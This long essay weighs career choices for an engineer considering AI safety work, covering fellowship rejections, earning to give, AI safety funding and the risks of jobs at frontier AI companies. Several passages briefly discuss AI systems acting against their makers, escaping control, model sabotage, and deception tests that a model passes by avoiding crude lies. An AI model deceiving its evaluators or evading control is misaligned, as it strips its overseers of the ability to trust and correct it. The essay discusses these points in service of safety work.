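Suppose the engineer applies for a fellowship and is rejected. She has learned little about her ability, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that a fifth of applicants are strong and have a 15% chance of getting into a programme each time they apply, while the rest have a 3% chance. The overall acceptance rate is then 5.4%, close to the rate at MATS. If she starts with no idea which group she belongs to, Bayes' rule gives the following.

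| What happens | Chance that she is a strong applicant |
|---|---|
| She hasn't applied yet | 20% |
| One rejection | 18% |
| Ten rejections, all based on independent judgements | 6% |
| Ten rejections that amount to three independent judgements | 14% |
| One acceptance | 56% |

One rejection is weak evidence about how good an applicant is, because even strong applicants are rejected 85% of the time in this example. An acceptance is much stronger evidence because it is rarer. The groups and percentages are invented, but the pattern will be similar wherever most good applicants are rejected.

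Selection is also noisy. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant describes interviewing with twelve mentors within a few weeks in 2024. Five accepted the applicant and seven did not. Thomas-Walters also cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 juniors. The average rating hardly changed between the first impression and a later assessment, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten. The two juniors who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

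In three successive rounds of MATS, the information in fellows' applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings their mentors later gave them, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026). Part of that is probably chance, since each round had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete records. In all three rounds, a coding test helped to predict who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026).

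These figures cover only people who got in, so they understate how well an application can identify someone who would struggle. But they suggest that reviewers can't reliably rank the good candidates. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine. Among 4,659 graduates of American programmes that train doctors to do research, measures such as grades and admission test scores did not predict how well students did or what careers they chose.

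Ten rejections deserve more attention than one, but less than ten independent rejections would. The engineer probably sent similar essays and the same CV each time, so a single weakness could explain all ten, such as an unclear essay, a lack of finished projects or no referee known in the field. She should change something before she applies again.

The stage at which an applicant is rejected will help her decide what to change. If nobody has asked to see her work, the problem may be her CV or the kind of role she is applying for. If she keeps reaching the final round, she is probably close and might only need more attempts. If she fails every practical test, she should examine the quality of her work more closely. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy* (2023) that poor performance in a job or a long trial is stronger evidence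 than a failed application, but still far from fatal. One commenter on the essay had been fairly mediocre in three internships before finding an area of research that suited them.

An applicant's rejection letters probably won't explain much. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost all encouraged people to reapply. That is good advice for someone who narrowly missed a place, but not for someone who applied for the wrong kind of role or can't get a visa. A few programmes are more helpful. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicants, and another programme tells its best unsuccessful candidates that they came close.

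People who reapply seem to do better than first-time applicants. In MATS's 2026 round, 15.2% of returning applicants made a mentor's shortlist, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). They may have improved, or learned how to write the application. But people with little hope of success may also have given up after their first attempt, which would raise the success rate among those who returned. So the engineer can't assume that reapplying would more than double her chances.

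Even ten rejections can't show how good an applicant would become with a year of guidance, because most employers are judging whether she could work with little help next month. Rejections from research programmes also don't show that she would be bad at security, operations or policy, which these programmes hardly test. She might be excellent at one of those, and it might be a job that employers find harder to fill.

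### Ana and Ben

Someone who could do several of these jobs has to consider who else is available. Suppose an organisation has one research post and one policy post, and two candidates, Ana and Ben. The figures show how much each candidate would achieve in each post, on a common scale.

| | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and better at research than at policy. With Ana in research and Ben in policy, they achieve 10 + 2 = 12. If they swap, they achieve 8 + 6 = 14, because Ana loses 2 by moving to policy but Ben gains 4 by moving to research. Her lead over Ben is 4 in research and 6 in policy, so policy is her comparative advantage even though she is better at research.

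The example assumes that there is one post of each kind. If the organisation could hire two researchers and no one for policy, Ana and Ben would achieve 16. It also assumes that Ana's two scores are fairly close. If she would achieve only 3 in policy, swapping would reduce the total from 12 to 9.

In a real job market, Ana has probably never met Ben and can't agree on a plan with him. She can still use the idea if she can predict roughly what will happen to the post she turns down. She should choose policy if

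8 − (what the policy post would achieve without her) > 10 − (what the research post would achieve without her)

The table applies this rule to four situations.

| If Ana turns a post down | Total with Ana in research | Total with Ana in policy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben takes it, whichever it is | 12 | 14 | Policy |
| Ben takes it if it is research, but nobody would take the policy post | 10 | 14 | Policy |
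| Nobody takes it | 10 | 8 | Research |
| Ben would take the research post, and Cara, who would achieve 9, would take the policy post | 19 | 14 | Research |

Ana shouldn't go into policy just because she has heard that the field needs policy people. She would do more good in research if nobody like Ben were ready to take the research post, or if the policy post already had a better candidate.

Thousands of people currently apply for research fellowships, while employers say they struggle to find heads of operations and people who know how government works. Someone who would be nearly as good in one of those roles as in research should therefore lean towards it. But if everyone in that position follows this advice in the same year, research will lose its best people and policy may have more candidates than posts, so they should check that the shortage still exists before spending two years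 preparing for such a role.

Employers do some of this coordinating for Ana when they choose whom to hire. She can apply for both kinds of post and see who responds. If she gets both offers, she will learn most of what she needs to know about Ben by asking each employer about its next candidate.

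## When is it better to earn money and donate it?

The engineer could also stay at the bank and pay somebody else to do the safety work. MacAskill made the best-known case for this choice with the example of Sophie, the graduate who could become a charity doctor on $50,000 a year. If she instead took up a lucrative career averaging $150,000, she could donate $100,000 a year and still live on a charity doctor's salary. MacAskill gave four reasons why her donations would do more good than her work as a doctor.

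Her $100,000 would pay for two charity doctors instead of one. She could also give it to the best charity she can find, whether or not that charity is hiring. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in developing countries achieve 60 times as much per dollar as the median programme. If climate change looks more urgent than malaria in fifteen years, she can easily redirect her donations, whereas a doctor would have to retrain. Finally, the charity could replace her as a doctor, but hardly anyone who took her place in the lucrative job would donate most of the salary.

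MacAskill then put a number on the advantage. As a conservative guess, a typical graduate could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one that would have employed her, and half the good from her own charity job would have happened anyway. Donating would therefore do

2 × 10 / 0.5 = 40

times as much good as taking the charity job. The freedom to change causes isn't in the sum, so counting it would raise the figure further.

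### What a good job offer does to the 40

Most of the figure of 40 comes from the factor of ten, which compares the best charity with whichever one offered the graduate a job. But if someone has an offer from a strong AI safety organisation, that may be the same organisation she would donate to. If so, the factor of ten becomes 1, and the overall figure falls from 40 to 4.

Her donations would also fund fewer than two people if those people are expensive. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year and she can donate $150,000, she pays for 0.75 of a researcher, and the result of the calculation falls from 4 to 1.5. The calculation also assumes that she would be no better at the job than the people she pays for. If she would be twice as good, the result falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and she should take the job.

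The remaining input, the half that would have happened anyway, could be too high or too low because replaceability is hard to estimate. So MacAskill's argument may still be right for a graduate choosing between an average charity and a trading firm, but it gives very little guidance to someone with an offer from one of the best organisations in the field.

Even with a good offer of direct work, someone who earns to give can change causes more easily. If a line of research turns out to be useless, a donor can stop funding it at once, while a researcher who has spent five years on it may be slow to notice. But direct work is often more flexible than it looks. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* points out that a good manager at a nonprofit can usually run a different kind of nonprofit.

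### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In its early years 80,000 Hours promoted earning to give so heavily that many people still think it is the organisation's main recommendation. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, MacAskill had admitted by 2015 that the emphasis was "a marketing strategy", though 80,000 Hours had also believed that a large proportion of people should earn to give. He now thought only a "small proportion" should. Organisations connected to effective altruism were reporting that they lacked talent more than money, and good ideas generally seemed to find funding. The post welcomed the change but found it odd that MacAskill hadn't mentioned the harm that some well-paid jobs do.

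The idea's reputation suffered more in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to earn to give, and 80,000 Hours had featured him on its page about the idea. 80,000 Hours has since written that it felt ashamed of having promoted him.

80,000 Hours now says it doesn't think earning to give is "typically the best way to make an impact", but it thinks many people should at least consider it. In its view, earning to give makes most sense for someone who would excel in a well-paid job, who already has one and doesn't want to leave, who is very unsure which problem matters most, or who cares about a field that needs money more than it needs people. Most people who earn to give donate 20% to 50% of their salary.

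Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google and, with his wife, gave away about $2 million over 13 years. In an illustration based on his job, an engineer earning $250,000 donates half of it, enough to pay almost two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. But in 2022 Kaufman left Google to help build a system that monitors wastewater for new pandemics. The couple now give much less and expect to do most of their good through their work.

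### How much money the field has

AI safety had very little money when 80,000 Hours first changed its advice, and it has far more now. The figures below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and a hiring announcement by Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025).

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
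| 2017 | about $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Donors connected to effective altruism |
| 2023 | about $46 million | Open Philanthropy alone |
| 2025 | over $400 million | Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2026 (planned) | about $1 billion | Coefficient Giving alone, for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks |

Coefficient Giving probably plans to spend less on AI safety in 2026 than the figure of over $1 billion that 80,000 Hours gives. In an interview published in September, chief executive Alexander Berger said he expected Coefficient to give away $2 billion this year across all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). About half of that is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The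 other billion has to cover biological risks and farm animals as well as AI. Even so, Coefficient is spending many times what it spent three years ago.

Far more money may follow. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up the fortunes that people at the AI companies intend to give away. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth around $220 billion in May. With the pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff, the total came to about $370 billion. If the owners give away 10% of that each year, they will donate $37 billion a year. The higher forecast of $100 billion a year requires valuations to double and the owners to give away about 13.5% each year.

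Both forecasts cover philanthropy of every kind, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme for what it calls AI resilience, but it has also hired someone to lead its grants for health and life sciences (Associated Press, 2026). If 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, far more than Coefficient spends on it now. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's donors would bring to Coefficient.

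### After the fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, just as Anthropic was going public. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18. They opened the next day at $111.50 but had fallen below $83 by November 24 (Reuters, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026). By December 4 they had recovered to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

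These swings change the value of the pledges by billions of dollars a day, but they haven't undermined the lower forecast. Ransohoff's total implies about $150 billion from Anthropic's founders and staff. At $83 a share, the founders' pledge alone is worth $112 billion. Based on estimates collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), staff pledges and the company's matching shares add about $66 billion. The price would have to fall to around $70 before Ransohoff's figure for Anthropic looked too high, and that ignores a separate charitable fund to which the company has given 5% of its shares. A fall in OpenAI's value would affect the forecast more, because the OpenAI Foundation accounts for most of it. After the shares began trading, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still quoted $37 billion a year.

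It is less certain when the money will arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Staff can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Canelakes quotes the company's filing, which describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

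Another weakness, according to TNW, is that if AI shares collapse, the people who investigate AI companies will lose funding just when the companies may be under most pressure to cut corners. The field has already lost a big donor suddenly. In 2022 a fund financed by FTX promised about $32 million to AI safety projects in seven months. When FTX went bankrupt that November, many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

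### Why money can sit unspent

A donation to a large fund does nothing until a grantmaker finds a use for it. The grantmaker looks for a promising project, or thinks of one and recruits somebody to run it. She then works out whether it would help, asks people who know the applicants about them, settles the amount and conditions, and writes a case for a senior colleague or the donor to approve. Much of this requires knowing the field well, so funders can't simply hire more people with general financial skills to do it.

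Suppose a fund has ten grantmakers who can each responsibly grant $30 million a year, and donors give it $500 million. The fund grants $300 million that year and leaves $200 million unspent. Another donation of $150,000 wouldn't change that year's grants; it would leave $200.15 million unspent. An eleventh grantmaker would let the fund grant another $30 million.

The $30 million is realistic. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than that in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he adds that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Delay can also prevent a project from starting. Coefficient once gave start-up money to two researchers who were leaving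 a major AI company and had other job offers. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient thinks a slower response would probably have lost them.

80,000 Hours isn't an independent source on this, because Coefficient is its main funder. Money might also go unspent because a fund's standards are too high. But several funders told 80,000 Hours the same thing, and Coefficient is hiring ten or more people to deal with it. Anyone with the judgement for grantmaking should probably consider it before becoming a donor. A grantmaker who places $30 million a year and makes 1% of it do good that it otherwise wouldn't adds $300,000, twice what the donor in the example gives.

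### What a small donor can do

A small donor can fund a project directly without waiting for a grantmaker at a large fund. Up to 2024, the median AI safety grant was $257,000 from Open Philanthropy and $25,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects. Small grants take almost as much checking as large ones, so a busy grantmaker has good reason to skip them. The Long-Term Future Fund may be slow now because it is in transition, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, though another organisation began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026.

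Suppose a former colleague of the engineer wants to spend four months studying how thieves could steal an AI model. He needs $30,000 and has never met a grantmaker. The engineer worked with him for three years and knows that he finishes what he starts. A large funder might need weeks to find that out.

Small donors can also support work that large funders won't. Coefficient's grantmakers rely on its main donor, Good Ventures, which has stopped funding some of the areas they used to support. An organisation that criticises AI companies may also not want to depend on people whose fortunes are in AI shares. Donations from someone who works at a bank are more independent of those companies, and less likely to stop if the shares crash.

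A project may be neglected because better-informed people have already turned it down. Before funding one, the engineer should ask who else has seen the proposal and what they said. If she doesn't have time for that, she could give to an established organisation that can say what it would do with another $50,000. If it can't say, her donation may sit unspent there, just as it might in a large fund.

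### A break-even case

Suppose a donor can give $150,000 a year, and a typical safety researcher costs $200,000 a year. Her donations would fund 0.75 of a researcher. She also has an offer for a safety research job, where her work would be worth 1.5 times a typical researcher's. If she declined, the person hired instead would do work worth 0.8 times a typical researcher's. Taking the job would therefore add the equivalent of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 of a typical researcher, so she would do slightly more good by donating.

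In general, she should donate if

donation / cost of a researcher > value of her work − value of her replacement's work

Here the two options are equal when she gives $140,000, assuming her money pays for work straight away. Suppose safety work loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because people will already have made some of the decisions it could have influenced. If her donation sits in a fund for a year, it is worth 0.6 instead of 0.75, and she should take the job. A delay of just under four months would be enough to reverse the result.

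The table shows how other changes affect it.

| What changes | Value of donating | Value of taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| The money waits one year | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The money waits two years | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| The $200,000 is only the researcher's salary, and the full cost is twice that | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| The person she displaces has an even chance of filling another safety post that would have stayed empty | 0.75 | 1.10 |
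| Her employer matches her donation | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| Her own work is worth 1.0 instead of 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

People often overlook the doubled cost. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, including taxes, benefits, computing and an office. The table favours donating by assuming that the researcher she pays for would otherwise have left the field. If he would have found another safety job, her money adds less. It adds nothing if the organisation already has the funds to hire him and lacks only someone to supervise him.

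Personal fit makes the largest difference to the value of the job. If her work would be worth 1.0, a donation of $40,000 would match it, and many software engineers could afford that. Few could afford to donate $150,000, which would take a salary of $300,000 for someone who donates half of it, or $750,000 for someone who donates a fifth.

The engineer at the bank might earn $180,000 and give a quarter of it, or $45,000. That would cover less than a quarter of the cost of employing a researcher, so if she were offered a job in which she would clearly do better than the person who would otherwise be hired, she should probably take it. But she doesn't have an offer yet, and she can donate while she finds out whether she could get one. She might do better to save some of the money, since $45,000 could support her through several months of training or a temporary contract.

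If she stays at the bank long term, she may find it hard to keep giving. 80,000 Hours says banking culture can make donating feel strange, and recommends making a public pledge and spending time with other donors. It says many people have kept to their plans this way.

When the engineer has an offer, she can ask the organisation whether it would rather have her or her donations. A manager might find the question awkward, but the leaders in Rethink Priorities' survey answered a similar one when they estimated how much money would make up for having to hire their second choice. Going by their rough averages, she would have to donate $45,000 a year for about two years to make up for turning down a junior post, and for about ten years to make up for turning down a senior one.

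## Could the work do harm, especially inside an AI company?

The estimate of 23,000 lives allowed for the possibility that safety work achieves nothing, but not that it makes a catastrophe more likely. The best-known way well-meant work can do that is by speeding up AI development.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Many researchers count this as safety work because it makes models do what their makers intend. It also made chatbots more useful, which attracts customers and investment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the technique has arguably sped up the whole field and so reduced the time left to deal with the risks.

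Faster progress isn't always worse. The world's supply of computing power keeps growing, so slowing research now might lead to a more sudden jump later, leaving people less time to adapt. An unusually careful company might also do some good by staying ahead of reckless ones. 80,000 Hours accepts both points but still thinks it's a reasonable rule to avoid work that mainly brings transformative AI closer.

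False reassurance is harder to notice. Suppose the engineer writes a test for deception, and a model passes because the test covers only crude lies. If the company then releases a model it would otherwise have held back, her test has done harm, even though everyone involved thinks it was useful. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving who now works at Anthropic, described this danger in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that a promising line of safety research might also draw people away from a better one, and that methods for controlling AI could help a small group seize power. He has also heard of people who did great safety work but annoyed someone important.

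Money and training can backfire too. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites Coefficient's early support for OpenAI, worth millions of dollars, which may have helped build one of the companies that people in AI safety now worry about. Fellowships teach skills that AI companies will pay for, and some graduates may use those skills to build more capable systems.

### How much can one engineer speed up AI?

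80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who thought that one person's work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) hardly matters. Around 6,000 authors attended the big machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by only 1/6,000.

Even a small speed-up from one engineer takes time away from everyone working on safety. Suppose progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and the engineer works on capabilities for ten years. AI then reaches the same point about 15 hours sooner. If 3,000 people work on safety, each loses 15 hours before that point, which adds up to about five years of work.

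The true figure is probably lower. The number of capabilities researchers has surely grown since 2021, and if it is now 60,000, the loss is six months. Progress also depends on computing power, so it grows more slowly than the number of researchers. But an engineer at a leading company may speed up progress more than the average conference author, and the calculation leaves out any danger from the particular systems she builds.

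The same reasoning suggests that safety research does fairly little harm. If its by-products speed up AI a tenth as much as capabilities work does, then even on the higher figure, the harm from ten years of safety research would offset six months of it. But a few techniques may have much larger side effects, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the obvious candidate. On the same figure, a training fellowship that sends eight people into safety and two into capabilities would lose the equivalent of one of the eight, or less if the two would have gone into capabilities anyway.

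### What a frontier company offers

80,000 Hours' recommendation on jobs at frontier AI companies is "it's complicated". It last substantially updated its review in August 2024, so the descriptions of the companies are dated. For instance, the review describes a legal struggle over whether OpenAI's nonprofit would keep direct control of the company. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of OpenAI. But most of the review's arguments don't depend on such details.

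A safety researcher inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than one outside. Someone who designs rules for releasing models can talk to the people who must follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most useful anywhere for people well suited to them, and can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. They are also among the best ways to gain career capital in AI.

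Karnofsky thinks that only a company whose models are among the best can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on competitors by attracting recruits with its responsible behavior, and publish evidence of how powerful models behave. For example, Anthropic adopted a policy in 2023 on which safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them. But these policies are voluntary, and critics have accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its own.

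Most jobs at these companies are not safety jobs. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding work on more powerful models, and jobs in sales, marketing, fundraising and general operations, unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed. Karnofsky is more favourable to ordinary business jobs at a company the applicant thinks is good. He is married to Anthropic's president and acknowledges that he isn't neutral.

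The engineer would probably apply for a security job, which 80,000 Hours guesses is beneficial however responsible the company is. Karnofsky's distinction between preventing theft and preventing sabotage could help her choose between such jobs. If ten companies have similar models and one becomes impossible to rob, thieves will steal from another, so the world is hardly any safer. But if attackers have secretly tampered with the models at seven companies, having reliable models at the other three is very valuable. Protection against sabotage therefore does some good even if only one company has it.

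The number of safety staff a company already has also matters. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris imagines a careless company where only ten people take seriously the risk that AI systems will act against their makers. He thinks those ten could reduce the danger substantially with measures that take few resources and don't get in anyone's way. Commenters doubted that many such measures exist, and that ten typical safety researchers would have the political skill to get them adopted. One commenter thought the ten would get about 0.3% of the company's computing power instead of the 3% Shlegeris had imagined.

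Shlegeris says his argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would try to introduce sensible safeguards anyway. It applies much better to xAI, which had two or three safety staff, according to Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg count. But someone who joined a team that small would have few allies when a safeguard might delay a product.

### Those who refuse and those who join

Some critics think people worried about AI should not take most jobs at AI companies. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked readers not to judge people who do safety work at these companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that there is "no career that seems to me to be as harmful" as working directly on the most advanced AI. He judged safety staff less harshly but warned that a company can easily label work as safety when it mainly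 makes money. Another commenter said they had met an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50% and was working on capabilities.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why someone might accept such a job while agreeing with much of this. After almost seven years researching AI risk, he was leaving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thinks AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence yet. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Even if the company does more harm than good, he thinks particular people could do good there.

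One reader commented that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job" and should work for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith answers such proposals by arguing that restraint only gives people more time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. That is a good reason to do safety research, but it doesn't show that he should do it at Anthropic. His argument for working there is that he fits the job and could learn things inside a company. He also admits that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the field's talent.

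A job can also change a person's views. 80,000 Hours warns that people absorb their colleagues' opinions, including the opinion that the risks are smaller than they had thought. Carlsmith published his views before he joined and plans to keep talking to outsiders, but he doesn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, because they may be right. Neither he nor the engineer could be sure of telling a good argument from social pressure.

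High pay makes it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours has found that some people stay longer than they think they should, partly because companies reward them for staying. This pressure may be strong at Anthropic, where many employees can't yet sell most of their shares. Carlsmith intends to live in a way that would let him quit or lose the value of his shares. A commenter on his essay asked why he would take shares at all, since he might have to conclude that a model was unsafe to release and lose a great deal of money as a result. The objection is a good one, because low living expenses would make the loss easier to bear but he would still have a financial reason to conclude that the model was safe.

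Employees may also lose some freedom to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used secret agreements of this kind but has since stopped. His own terms at Anthropic require approval only for what he writes about his work there. He can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he was still posting long essays on AI in January 2026. A new recruit without his reputation might not get such terms.

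Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) quotes his farewell letter, which describes "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". One resignation can't show how common his experience is, but he was doing the kind of job that 80,000 Hours considers most promising.

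### "Someone else would do it anyway"

According to 80,000 Hours, "someone else would take the job anyway" is a weak defence for doing harmful work at an AI company, even though these companies get many applications. A company that offers a candidate a job probably thinks she is better than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, a better worker does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit means more work gets done. And if she believes the work is harmful, she has a strong common-sense reason not to do it herself, even if someone else would.

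MacAskill took the defence more seriously. He described two situations in which it could be right to take a morally controversial job in order to donate the pay. In one, Sophie takes a job at a petrochemical company, where the carbon dioxide she helps to produce harms everyone slightly. If whoever would otherwise have taken the job would have caused at least as much harm, she has made nobody worse off, and her donations make other people better off.

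The danger from AI also falls on everyone, so a capabilities engineer could use this argument if she advances AI no faster than the runner-up for her job would have. But a good engineer probably would advance it faster. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much, she adds only 10% of her work at that company, but if the runner-up then takes a job at a rival that would have stayed empty, the industry has gained a whole engineer. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis inefficiently and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. An engineer who deliberately worked badly at an AI company would be deceiving her employer and would probably lose her job.

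In MacAskill's other situation, the job makes some people worse off, but the worker doesn't intend the harm and achieves a much greater good. The good has to be much greater because most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to provide an equal benefit. MacAskill doubts, for instance, that it would be right to bomb a factory and kill 100 civilians to save 101.

On the higher of the earlier figures, ten years of capabilities work deprives the safety field of five years of one researcher's work. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, the engineer would have to donate $100,000 a year just to replace the loss, and several times that to meet MacAskill's condition. A safety researcher whose by-products set the field back by six months of work over ten years would meet it easily, provided the research itself is useful.

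People offered a safety job often have more reason to accept it when they consider who would do it instead. If a careful candidate turns down the job of deciding whether a model is safe to release, the company may hire someone who is easier to persuade.

### A 49% chance of making things worse

Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky in an interview whether a well-chosen project was 60% likely to help or more like "51/49". Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", and suggested "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount. His reputation for thinking there is a 49% chance that his actions make things worse comes from a paraphrase of this answer. He still called AI safety a great cause and urged listeners to look for jobs in it.

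Karnofsky was talking about effects on everyone who will ever live, over billions of years. On that scale, he thinks even giving out bed nets against malaria has close to an even chance of doing harm. He found Wiblin's suggestion of 60/40 more reasonable for some kinds of safety work over the next few decades.

If a project does an amount of good *G* with probability *p*, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm, its expected impact is

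*pG* − (1 − *p*)*G* = (2*p* − 1)*G*

With *p* = 0.51, only 2% of *G* is left, and with *p* = 0.6, 20% is left. If the engineer would save 23,000 lives in expectation when her work helps, those discounts leave 460 and 4,600 lives. Using *p* = 0.6 suits the 23,000 estimate better, because that estimate includes only people alive now, and what happens to them depends mostly on the next few decades.

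The 23,000 came from a guess about how much each doubling of the field reduces the risk. If she had already subtracted projects that backfire when she made that guess, she shouldn't discount the figure for them again.

The formula also assumes that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. The table shows how much of *G* is left when the two differ.

| Chance that the work helps | Harm half as large as the benefit | Equally large | Twice as large |
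|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26.5% | 2% | −47% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | −20% |
| 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% |

Someone who doubts whether human control of AI would be good in the long run might naturally assume that the possible harm and benefit of safety work are equally large, since the whole future is at stake either way. That assumption is less natural for a particular job. If a company releases nearly every model it builds, a misleading test rarely changes its decision, while a test that exposes a real danger might. The harm from testing would then be smaller than the benefit. For someone who makes models more powerful in order to study them, the harm could easily be larger.

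If the work has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm, its expected impact is negative once the harm is just over 4% larger than the benefit. Nobody can compare a career's effects on the far future that precisely, so someone who really believes the odds are 51/49 can't rely on the difference of two percentage points.

The odds of doing more good than harm look better for a large group than for one person. If 5,000 people each had an independent 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, the group would do more good than harm about 92% of the time, compared with about 54% for a group of 100. Karnofsky similarly says that doubling all the work on AI safety would probably be better than a 51/49 bet. But people in the field read the same papers and often share the same assumptions, so adding more of them won't help if they are all wrong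 about the same thing.

Jesse Clifton was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent s-risks, futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. In the announcement of his departure (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), he explained that over about a year he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning that nobody can say whether they would increase or decrease total suffering. He therefore thought he shouldn't lead the organisation.

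Someone who is clueless in this sense has no probability to put into the formula, unlike someone who believes in a 51% chance. Clifton moved partly into funding animal welfare work, but wasn't confident that this avoided the problem. Other researchers on the organisation's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue.

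The engineer faces the same problem if she stays at the bank. The effects of a payment system over billions of years are also unknowable, so if she discounts safety work for that reason, she has to discount everything else in the same way. Uncertainty counts against safety work in particular only if that work could backfire in a specific way that her other options couldn't.

### Acting without knowing the sign

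*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading effort across several causes and moral views. People could donate to different causes, help others choose between them, or specialise in one while others specialise elsewhere. If each cause is probably worthwhile, spreading effort makes a single mistake less likely to ruin everything. But a commenter pointed out that it doesn't help people who are truly clueless, because they have no more reason to support a cause than to oppose it. The author conceded much of this and leaned towards helping people and animals nearby. Spreading effort also gives the engineer little guidance, since she has only one career and other people already work on other causes.

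She could instead look for work that seems good on several views. Someone who fears that AI systems will escape control may want a few closely supervised AI projects, while someone who fears a human dictator may want many independent ones. They may therefore disagree about a law that reduces the number of projects. Protecting models from tampering looks good on both views, because a tampered model could serve either a hostile AI or an ambitious official. Looking for work like this seems the most useful response, though it can still go wrong. As Wiblin mentioned to Karnofsky, some researchers hope that fear of sabotage will discourage countries from racing to build powerful AI. If so, better protection could make a race more likely.

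If the engineer joins an AI company, she can decide beforehand what would make her leave. Carlsmith has done this in general terms. He would treat being unable to write what he wants as a strong reason to leave, and if he concludes the job was a mistake, he aspires to admit it and go. Someone under pressure could easily persuade herself that such conditions didn't yet apply, so she might choose stricter ones, such as leaving if her managers move her from security to product work for more than three months, or if the company releases a model without a safeguard it had promised. She could give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI and keep a year's expenses in savings.

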